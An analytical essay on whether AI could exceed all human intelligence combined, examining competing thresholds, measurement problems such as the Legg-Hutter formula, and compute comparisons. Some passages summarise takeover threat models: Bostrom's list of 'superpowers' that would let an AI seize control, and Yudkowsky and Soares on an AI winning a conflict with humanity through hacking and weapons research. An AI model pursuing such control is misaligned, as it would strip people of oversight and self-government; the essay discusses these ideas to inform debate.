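# Can AI exceed all human intelligence combined, and would it still need human political judgement?

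## The claim that AI will exceed all human intelligence combined

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on January 22, 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" in about five years, by 2030 or 2031. Larry Fink, the chief executive of BlackRock, had asked him what success with AI or space technology would look like in ten or twenty years. Musk first said that he did not know what would happen in ten years, then said there might be "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year", or the year after at the latest (World Economic Forum, 2026). The only reason he gave for these forecasts was the rate at which AI was progressing, and he did not explain what he meant by "smarter".

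Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar forecast at a summit in India that February. In his speech, which is available on Dailymotion, he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity "could reside inside ...". He added that he could be wrong, and repeated the forecast in March (Fortune, 2026). Some critics answer that such comparisons have no clear meaning. Others answer that people will still have to make political decisions together, however clever the machines become. The strength of either answer depends on what exactly the forecasters are comparing.

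### Three thresholds

Musk and Altman expect what is usually called superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. This definition doesn't specify which people, or how many of them combined, and the term is used for at least three different thresholds.

- The *individual threshold*: the AI does better than any single person taken as a whole.
- The *expert threshold*: the AI does better than the best human specialist at virtually every task.
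- The *combined threshold*: the AI does better than all of humanity taken together.

An AI could pass the individual threshold and still fall short of the expert one. A decathlete can outscore every sprinter over ten events and lose the 100 metres, and an AI could likewise beat each person on some overall tally while the best cardiologist remained better at cardiology. An AI that passed the expert threshold could still fall short of the combined one, because groups can do things that none of their members can do alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) remarked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip. An AI that was better than each engineer at that engineer's job would still have to do all 400 jobs. Perhaps it could run as 400 copies, but whether it then passed the combined threshold would depend on whether "the AI" means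 one system or every copy of it. Altman's forecast counts everything in the data centres, while Musk's refers to "AI" without specifying which is meant.

The older definitions use the expert threshold. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to beat the grandmaster at chess and the barrister at cross-examination, so the definition goes beyond the individual threshold, even though "any man" sounds like a comparison with one person at a time. It does not require the machine to surpass people working together.

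Bostrom's 1998 definition, which is close to Good's, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can perform tasks no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

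The threshold of all human intelligence combined entered the debate with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a survey of how researchers define human-level AI, notes that the book uses "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity" as one of its units of comparison. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom pictures machine progress as a curve that rises past human level, later passes the point where a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and then reaches what he calls strong superintelligence. He also applied the combined comparison to individual skills. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategizing and technology research. An AI has one of these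 superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

Since then journalists and politicians have used "superintelligence" for both higher and lower thresholds. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, explained it to readers of Fortune as AI "smarter than all humans combined", and reported Altman's view that the world was already starting to slip towards it. Yet when Altman described superintelligence in India a month later, he used the data-centre comparison and then a much lower expert threshold for two occupations, saying that at some point it would run a major company better than any executive and do better research than "our best scientists".

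In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, introduced a bill that stretches the term "artificial superintelligence" to cover weaker systems. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or AI that someone could easily modify to that level. Another clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equals people over a broad range of tasks passes none of the three thresholds, but the bill would still ban it, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.

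So the labels no longer show which level of AI is harder to reach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) normally means the human-level stage that comes before superintelligence, whatever threshold is used for superintelligence. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that by AGI he means a system with all human cognitive capabilities, up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. A system could therefore be superintelligent under the bill's definition without being AGI under his.

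Within days, reports of Musk's remarks similarly presented a possibility as fact. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) has him stating that AI was already smarter than any individual human in 2026, when he had said that it might be by the end of that year.

Sliding between thresholds is misleading because different arguments rest on different ones. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds "smarter-than-human" AI this decade, and the systems whose arrival it tries to date are ones "more capable than any human". This warning doesn't depend on the combined threshold, so showing that "smarter than all of humanity" is nonsense would not refute it. Sliding between thresholds can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. An AI that outperforms every mathematician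 at mathematics is strong evidence about one part of the expert threshold but, without further argument, little evidence about the combined one.

### Ways of getting there

*Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading-group guides, sets out the three possible forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

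Each of these routes past the expert threshold changes what it means to exceed all human intelligence combined. A collective superintelligence can be compared with humanity directly, because both are collections of smaller intellects, and the comparison depends on their numbers and organisation. For a speed superintelligence, the equivalent number of people depends on the task. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. For a quality superintelligence, there may be no equivalent number of people, since adding more people who cannot do something need not produce a group that can.

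Good gave the reason to think AI might pass the later thresholds soon after the earlier ones. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called the result an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, at the expert threshold or beyond, within months or a few years. (Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and called months or years "moderate".) How fast the loop would run depends on whether the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the effort put into finding them.

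Good's argument also jumps from one threshold to a higher one. It takes a whole industry to design advanced machines. A machine better than any one designer will help that industry, but to be the main driver of its own improvement, it has to contribute more than everyone else combined. Bostrom calls this point "crossover", and much of the disagreement about takeoff is about how close it is to human level.

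### Four objections

Critics of forecasts like Musk's tend to raise four distinct objections together, and each needs its own answer. They say that the comparison is meaningless, that it is too vague to test, that such an AI is impossible, and that it is unlikely.

If the comparison is meaningless, there is no fact about whether an AI is smarter than humanity, just as there is no fact about whether chess is heavier than music. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is worth having, so people with different values will draw the boundaries of intelligence differently, and measurement alone cannot settle who is right. But they also give health as an example of a thick concept, and we can sensibly say that a marathon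 runner is healthier than a patient in intensive care. Values make some comparisons contestable, but that alone does not show that comparing an AI with all of humanity is meaningless.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do explicitly object that the claim is vague. They write that humanity's collective intelligence seems "difficult, if not impossible, to operationalize", meaning to make measurable. This is a weaker objection, because a vague forecast can still have clear cases of success and failure, just as a truckload of sand is clearly a heap even though nobody can say how many grains make one. A forecaster can also reduce the vagueness by naming the tasks and tests in advance. Bostrom partly does this by describing superpowers skill by skill, though his account leaves open how to measure the rest of civilisation's hacking or strategizing.

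The claim that AI can never exceed all human intelligence combined is much harder to defend. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, names just two things he is confident no machine can do: break the laws of physics, and compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. On his account, people can't do either, even with unlimited time and machines to help them, so neither limit gives humanity an edge. Fox also recalls earlier claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, both of which machines later did. None of this shows that anyone can build an AI that exceeds all human intelligence combined, still less by 2031, but it does put the burden of proof on those who say it can never happen. Some who say "never" mean something narrower. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing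 Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience at Davos that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, would never reach humanlike intelligence. He was ruling out one approach, and he has founded a company to try a different one.

The remaining objection is that such an AI is unlikely, or unlikely soon. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thinking would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would hold it back. Musk himself told Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor for deploying AI, since chip production was growing exponentially and electricity supply by only a few per cent a year. *Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff unconvincing, though its author adds in the discussion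 below it that a weak case does not make the conclusion false. These objections concern evidence and dates, and new evidence can overturn them.

The four positions are not all consistent with one another. A meaningless claim has no probability, so a critic cannot hold both that the comparison is meaningless and that AI will probably not pass the test, unless the critic means that AI would probably fail on any reading of the comparison. A year of startling results in AI would count against "impossible" and "unlikely" but not against "meaningless". Similarly, someone who thinks the comparison is meaningless cannot cite the mistakes of present systems as proof that AI falls short of humanity, because that conclusion depends on the same comparison.

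### Two theses and three senses of "need"

Two theses come out of these disputes. One is that the combined threshold is *ill-posed*, because "smarter than all of humanity" does not define a condition that an AI could meet or fail until someone specifies which tasks count, how much each counts, and what "humanity" means. It could mean the sum of individuals, or organised humanity, in which people work through institutions such as markets, science, firms and governments. This thesis builds on the charges of meaninglessness and vagueness and does not depend on AI progress being slow.

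The other thesis is that even a very advanced AI would need *collective political judgement*, meaning decisions on shared matters that people reach together through voting, deliberation, representation and contestation. "Need" could mean at least three things here.

An AI might need people's judgement to decide *well*. If people know things about their own lives that reach a decision only when they take part in making it, then an AI that excludes them will choose worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a claim of this kind, about the quality of answers, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that a society can apply its full intelligence to its problems only if it is democratic.

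An AI that exceeded all human intelligence combined might still need human political judgement to decide rightfully. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to rule, but a ruler can make excellent decisions without it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that when large corporations alone promote their vision of AGI, whose values win becomes a question of "power divorced from legitimacy". Better corporate foresight would not make that power legitimate.

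Or people might have to keep making the final decisions in order to stay *safe*, because the AI could be mistaken or want the wrong things. Good recognized this in 1965, writing, in the passage as Bookmate reproduces it, that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. If people one day had good grounds to trust an AI completely, the argument from safety would no longer apply, but the argument from legitimacy would be as strong as before.

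Altman's speech in India shows how easily the senses merge. New Kerala's *Sam Altman Hails India's Sovereign AI Leadership at Delhi Summit* (2026) reports that he called the democratisation of AI the only fair and safe path, and warned against leaving it centralised in one company or country. Fairness and safety are different reasons, and a policy could satisfy one without the other. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reports that he also called for a global body to coordinate AI governance. A person can evidently expect AI to outdo the best executives and scientists before long and still want human institutions to govern it.

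Either thesis could be true without the other. Even if the combined threshold can't be clearly defined, an AI might still set interest rates better than any committee of economists, and the lack of a definition would be no reason to keep the committee in charge. If the threshold is clear and an AI has passed it at every task, including political judgement, the case for consulting people in order to decide well would be seriously weakened. But even the best surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. Likewise, a *handover*, which means giving an AI final authority over how to govern society and not just tasks to carry out, would still raise the question of its right to that authority.

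## Whether intelligence can be ranked from lower to higher

Temperature goes from lower to higher. Of any two rooms, either one is warmer or they are equally warm, and nobody has to decide first which kinds of warmth count. If intelligence were like that, a forecaster could mark humanity's level on the scale and ask when AI will pass it. People who call "smarter than humanity" meaningless usually deny that any such scale exists. Their argument runs like this:

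1. Intelligence has many dimensions, such as memory, calculation, planning and reading other people's moods, and a system can be strong on some and weak on others.
2. There is no neutral way to decide how much each dimension counts.
3. So "smarter than" has no fixed meaning.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies the first premise, even among people who expect superintelligence soon. Those people disagree with the critics about the second premise or, more often, about whether the conclusion follows.

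### From Kelly's ladder to strange intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He objects to graphs like the one in Bostrom's book, which put intelligence on a single scale, like loudness, from a small animal up to a genius. If that were right, he says, we should be able to rank parrots, horses, octopuses and gorillas from least to most intelligent. Zoologists have many measures of how animals think, but no single one that would produce such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other ways.

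He also predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but that no single AI will do better at everything people do. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. But this prediction compares AIs with people, so he can't also hold that the comparison is meaningless.

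His reason is an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists. But such trade-offs apply only when resources are fixed. A modern phone does arithmetic faster than a 1970s pocket calculator, and also takes photographs, because it has far more circuitry. A general system can also use specialised ones, so an AI that can run a chess engine can play chess as well as the engine does.

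In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it. They write that intelligence, especially across species, "is not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". But they think the more important mistake is to focus on intelligence at all. They argue that AI's effects on the world depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe most of their power to tools rather than biology. AI should therefore be compared with trained people who have their tools, including AI. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". This wording implies that the idea makes sense on some definitions. Their objection in those cases is a factual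 one about how far AI can get ahead of skilled people in fields like forecasting, where chance limits what anyone can predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right to focus on power, but that doesn't show that intelligence can't be ranked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, until someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. He now thinks power comes less from scheming than from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. If Patel is right, an AI could be far ahead of everyone in science and have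 little power, or have a great deal of power without being much of a scientist.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. To turn this into one number, someone has to list the types of task, weight them, score the system on each and combine the scores. They argue that if one scoring method, Model X, gives a system 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

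Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why this matters more for AI than for people. We are used to certain abilities going together in humans, a pattern they call "familiar intelligence". AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even within a single area, it will probably sometimes combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. "Strange" here means unlike us, not defective. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog because its way of life and nervous system are less like ours, and an AI is stranger still.

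An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but this doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. Nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that a language model is generally intelligent. In people, such scores may go along with a wider set of abilities, but we can't assume that the same is true of machines.

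Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Kelly, also make a forecast. They think an AI that far surpasses us in many areas but keeps some weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything, and that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. This forecast is less convincing. A different architecture is a good reason to expect an AI's weak spots to differ from ours, but if all its abilities are improving, it is not much of a reason to expect the weakest to stay below human level.

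### Comparing without weights

Suppose examiners mark two systems, A and B, out of ten for mathematics, translation and settling quarrels.

| System | Mathematics | Translation | Settling quarrels | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

A is ahead if the three tasks have equal weight, but B is ahead if settling quarrels counts for 60 per cent of the total and mathematics and translation for 20 per cent each. If mathematics and translation always share the remainder equally, the lead changes when the weight on settling quarrels reaches about 41 per cent. The marks give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that level.

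The result under equal weights depends on how the examiners happen to mark, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. If they mark quarrels out of 20 instead of ten, doubling both systems' marks for that task, B wins by 25 to 22. If they keep marking out of ten but count family quarrels and neighbours' quarrels as separate tasks, with the same marks for each, B also wins. This example supports the second premise.

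Now suppose A gets better at settling quarrels and its mark rises from 2 to 7. A then does at least as well as B at every task and better at two of them. This relation is called *dominance*. No choice of weights can put B ahead, because A's lead in the weighted average is the sum of each task's weight times the difference in marks, and none of the differences is negative. This holds whether the examiners mark out of ten or twenty, and however finely they divide the tasks, provided that better work never gets a lower mark. But if each system is better than the other at something, either can win, because someone can put nearly all the weight on a task that system does better.

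So both premises can be true and the conclusion false. If A dominates B, then A is smarter than B on every weighting, so "smarter than" has a definite meaning in that case even though nobody has found the correct weights. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way, but plenty of useful relations also leave some pairs unordered. For example, "ancestor" has a clear meaning even though two cousins are usually not each other's ancestors.

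### A universal measure and its reference machine

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the neutral weighting that the second premise rules out. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into a formula.

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, which is just a number. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this mould. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer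 could simulate, including ones with an element of chance, on the condition that the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so a ten-digit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-digit program gives about a millionth.

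Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A polynomial that gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58 fits the evidence equally well, but we think 10 is the intelligent answer. The weighting rewards agents, on average, for guessing this way.

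The measure gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher. AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the best expected reward, scores highest. No computer could run AIXI, and none can calculate $K$ exactly, so nobody can directly measure a chatbot's universal intelligence.

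The formula also deals with Patel's problem about Stalin, even though it starts from almost the same definition. It compares how much each agent would achieve in the same environments. Stalin's police force would be part of the environment, so any other agent in his position would have it too.

The trouble comes from $K$, the length of the shortest program, which depends on the language the program is written in or, formally, on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew this and thought it did little harm. A program for one machine will run on another if you put a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator. They wrote that this will be small for reasonable machines. But $K$ is in the exponent, so a translator of 100 binary digits, which is short for software, can change an environment's weight by a factor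 of $2^{100}$, or about a thousand billion billion billion.

Anyone who wants a particular ranking can get it by choosing the right reference machine. For example, they could alter an ordinary machine so that the one-digit program "0" produces chess and every other program has to begin with a hundred 1s. The new machine can still compute everything the old one could, but chess now has a weight of one half and all other environments together have a weight of at most $2^{-100}$, so Deep Blue outranks practically everyone it can beat. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the general result that, with the right reference machine, an agent's performance in any single chosen environment determines its score to any desired accuracy.

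Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine. That choice is fairly harmless when the task is only to predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor based on the same weights makes only a limited number of mistakes on a deterministic computable sequence, and that a different machine changes this limit by a constant. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of machine can drastically change what AIXI does.

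Requiring a natural machine instead of such a perverse one doesn't settle which machine to use. One proposal is to allow only machines that need a short translator to run on some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Everyday programming languages aren't a neutral standard either, because people designed them so that the things people want to do take few lines, and the formula was supposed to leave out human preferences. The formula is still a useful idealisation, and it makes precise the difference between a broad agent and a narrow one, but it doesn't refute the second premise.

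### What the "no free lunch" theorems show

Some critics say that mathematics rules out a generally superior intelligence. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. These show, roughly, that every search method does equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

A small example about prediction shows why. A predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and guesses the third. Each of the four possible opening pairs is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. Across all eight, an expert statistician does no better than someone who always guesses 0 or who looks for a pattern and bets against it.

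The theorems show that no method is best in every possible world. A method succeeds because it suits the problems it is used on. The theorems don't rule out a system that outdoes people at the problems this world presents, because those problems are a tiny and unusually orderly selection from all the possible ones. If they did rule that out, they would also rule out people doing better than chance. Giving every possible problem equal weight is a strange choice, since most possible problems have no pattern to find. The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because it gives simple environments more weight.

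Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy, however foolish, is *Pareto optimal* across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy dominates it. This is because, for any policy, some possible environment rewards it. One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how this can happen. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

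So dominance doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it does require a list of them, and the list can't include every conceivable situation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that the usual lists are anthropocentric. They tend to omit things people can't do, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to measure intelligence as such. It matters less here, because people who ask whether AI will outdo humanity mostly want to know about the work that people now do and care about, so a list of human tasks is the right one.

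### Jumbo jets, tree shrews and chimpanzees

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies familiar objections to superintelligence with seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One argument is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because there is no agreed way to measure it. A machine could match the average person's height, volume, weight or any of infinitely many other measures, such as the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Any future machine would therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. A footnote adds that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

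The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to improve very fast, calls this its favourite response in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It also asks whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. The group advises ignoring such puzzles and saying with confidence that a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

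The parody shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since size has many dimensions and no neutral weighting, yet jumbo jets are still larger than people. But the example works because the jet is longer, taller, wider and heavier than any person, so it comes out larger on any sensible way of combining those measurements. The snake is longer than a person but much thinner, so whether it is larger depends on what you want to know. The parody therefore leaves open whether future AI will be more like the jet or the snake, which is what Kelly and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are making predictions about.

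Another of the seven arguments targets the view that people with AI will always be ahead of AI. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that no machine could ever be larger than that same machine and a human together. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools sounds similar, but it has a serious version. Adding a person always adds size but doesn't always add skill, since someone who keeps overruling a stronger chess engine makes the team worse. Experiments have to determine whether people and AI are *complements* at a task, meaning that together they do better than the AI alone, and the answer can differ between tasks.

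In a second comparison, which goes further than the jet, the AI Futures Project says there may be no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. Someone who had only ever met tree shrews and had to prepare for Mozart's arrival would need to know this. The group expects AI eventually to be so far ahead of people that any remaining quibbles about ranking intelligence will seem just as unimportant.

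One mind can be smarter than another without dominating it, that is, without being better at every task. Mozart was almost certainly worse than a tree shrew at catching insects, and people are worse than Kelly's squirrel at keeping track of several thousand acorns, but it would be absurd to deny that people are smarter than squirrels. Nobody who thinks about it would give the squirrel's advantage enough weight to reverse the ranking. People can also use their strengths to make up for a weakness. A person who had to keep track of that many acorns would draw a map, but a squirrel has no similar way to make up for its lack of mathematics.

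This second reason supports the AI Futures Project's case more than the comparison does. An AI that is good enough at programming and research may be able to fix its weaknesses or build tools to compensate for them. But some weaknesses may be harder to compensate for, and we can't tell which from the tree shrew.

The group also notes that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and that language models' scores on different benchmarks may be correlated in a similar way. Such correlations make the choice of weights matter less, though they don't show which weights are correct. If a system that is ahead on one test is usually ahead on the rest, most weightings will put most systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would answer that a correlation among tests may not hold for tasks unlike those tests.

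In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. They also grant that more computing hardware won't always make AI smarter, that more intelligence won't always bring more power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees and been to the moon. They don't think any of these complications is a reason to expect AI to stop near the human level.

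This reply shifts the comparison to who would prevail if people and a very capable AI wanted different things, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A contest can have a winner without anyone assigning neutral weights to different abilities, just as we can tell who won a chess game without adding up each player's skill in openings and endgames. An AI like system A could have serious weaknesses and still win a conflict that depended on hacking and weapons research. So even if the argument from many dimensions were entirely successful, it would be no reason to feel safe. However, a contest ranks the two sides only for that contest, and winning it would not make the AI a better translator or a better judge.

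### Which version survives

Kelly's conclusion goes too far. A machine that beat people at every task on a reasonable list would be smarter than people in a clear sense, and his own prediction relies on that sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's narrower claim, that no single number for general intelligence is free of arbitrary choices, is much easier to defend. Legg and Hutter made the most rigorous attempt to find such a number, but it failed because their measure also depends on arbitrary choices.

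One system can rank above another without being better at everything, provided it comes out ahead on every reasonable weighting of their abilities. Mozart ranks above a tree shrew in this way. A gap in an AI's abilities is therefore serious, for this comparison, when someone could reasonably give it enough weight to reverse the ranking. If an AI beat people at everything except burying acorns, that gap would not be serious, but it would be very serious if the exception were telling truth from falsehood. In that second case, "smarter than people" would be neither true nor false of the AI until someone specified how much that failing matters.

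The expert threshold mostly avoids this problem. An AI that does better than the best specialist at virtually every task comes close to dominating the specialists, so we can recognise it without a scale. "Virtually" allows some exceptions, which should be judged by their seriousness, not their number, because the number depends on how finely the tasks are divided. The individual threshold is harder to apply because it compares an AI with a person "taken as a whole". Unless one dominates the other, the comparison requires weighting their abilities. The combined threshold has the same difficulty and also needs a rule for adding up the abilities of billions of people.

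Claims about amounts of intelligence are the hardest to support. Dominance can show that one system is ahead of another, but not that it is ten times as intelligent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that nobody can draw an exponential curve of intelligence without a scale for the vertical axis. The lack of a scale is a smaller problem for Good's intelligence explosion than it seems, because his feedback loop only needs AI to keep getting better at designing AI, and researchers can measure that progress without settling what intelligence is.

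More testing won't determine how to rank a system like A in its original form, with marks of 9, 9 and 2. A company that wants a mathematician and a town that wants someone to settle its feuds can agree on every mark in the table and still disagree about which system is smarter.

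## What humanity's combined capacity could mean

The company and the town disagree about how much each ability counts. Even if they agreed, anyone comparing an AI with all of humanity would still have to decide how to combine the abilities of eight billion people. Suppose the task is to design an airliner. Humanity's capacity could mean the total processing power of everyone's brains, or the abilities of the best person at each part of the job. It could also mean the design a judge would choose if everyone alive submitted one, or what Boeing could produce with ten years and a large budget, with or without AI.

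These are five very different standards. An AI that designed a mediocre but airworthy aircraft would probably beat anything one person could produce alone, but it would still be far behind Boeing.

### Adding up brains

The simplest reading counts operations per second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report called *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Eight billion brains at that rate make

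$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{15} = 8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations a second. AI exceeds humanity, on this reading, when the world's AI chips can do more than that.

The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a unit for AI hardware, also does about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so one chip matches one brain by this measure. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, doubling roughly every seven months. If that pace held through the year, the stock in December 2026 is about 45 million, or $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second, which is about 1/180 of the human total. At the same pace, the stock would match the human total in the spring of 2031, after seven and a half more doublings.

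This is very near Musk's date, but the agreement means little because Carlsmith's main method gave a range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second for one brain. The chips would pass humanity in mid-2027 at the low figure and in early 2035 at the high one. Altman's forecast about data centres sounds more like this reading than Musk's does. At the same rate of growth, the chips would have about a sixteenth of humanity's total at the end of 2028, so Altman would be right in these terms only if a brain were equivalent to no more than about $6 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second.

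Even an exact sum would be a poor guide to what humanity or AI can do. There were about a billion people in 1800, so by this measure humanity is now eight times as capable. But eight billion people with the knowledge and institutions of 1800 could not have made penicillin or landed anyone on the moon. The sum also depends on which operations are counted. If we count mental arithmetic, at one calculation per person per second, humanity manages eight billion a second and an ordinary phone does a hundred times as many.

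Adding up brains also assumes that people can divide any job between them. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much depends on the part of a job that they can't divide. In the formula that now bears his name, if a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence and $n$ workers split the rest, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If 5 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence, ten workers are about 7 times as fast as one and a thousand are nearly 20 times as fast, but even eight billion can't be more than 20 times as fast.

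That formula leaves out the effort of cooperating. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a project has to talk to everyone else, $n$ people need $n(n-1)/2$ conversations. Ten people need 45, and a thousand need almost half a million. This led to his rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

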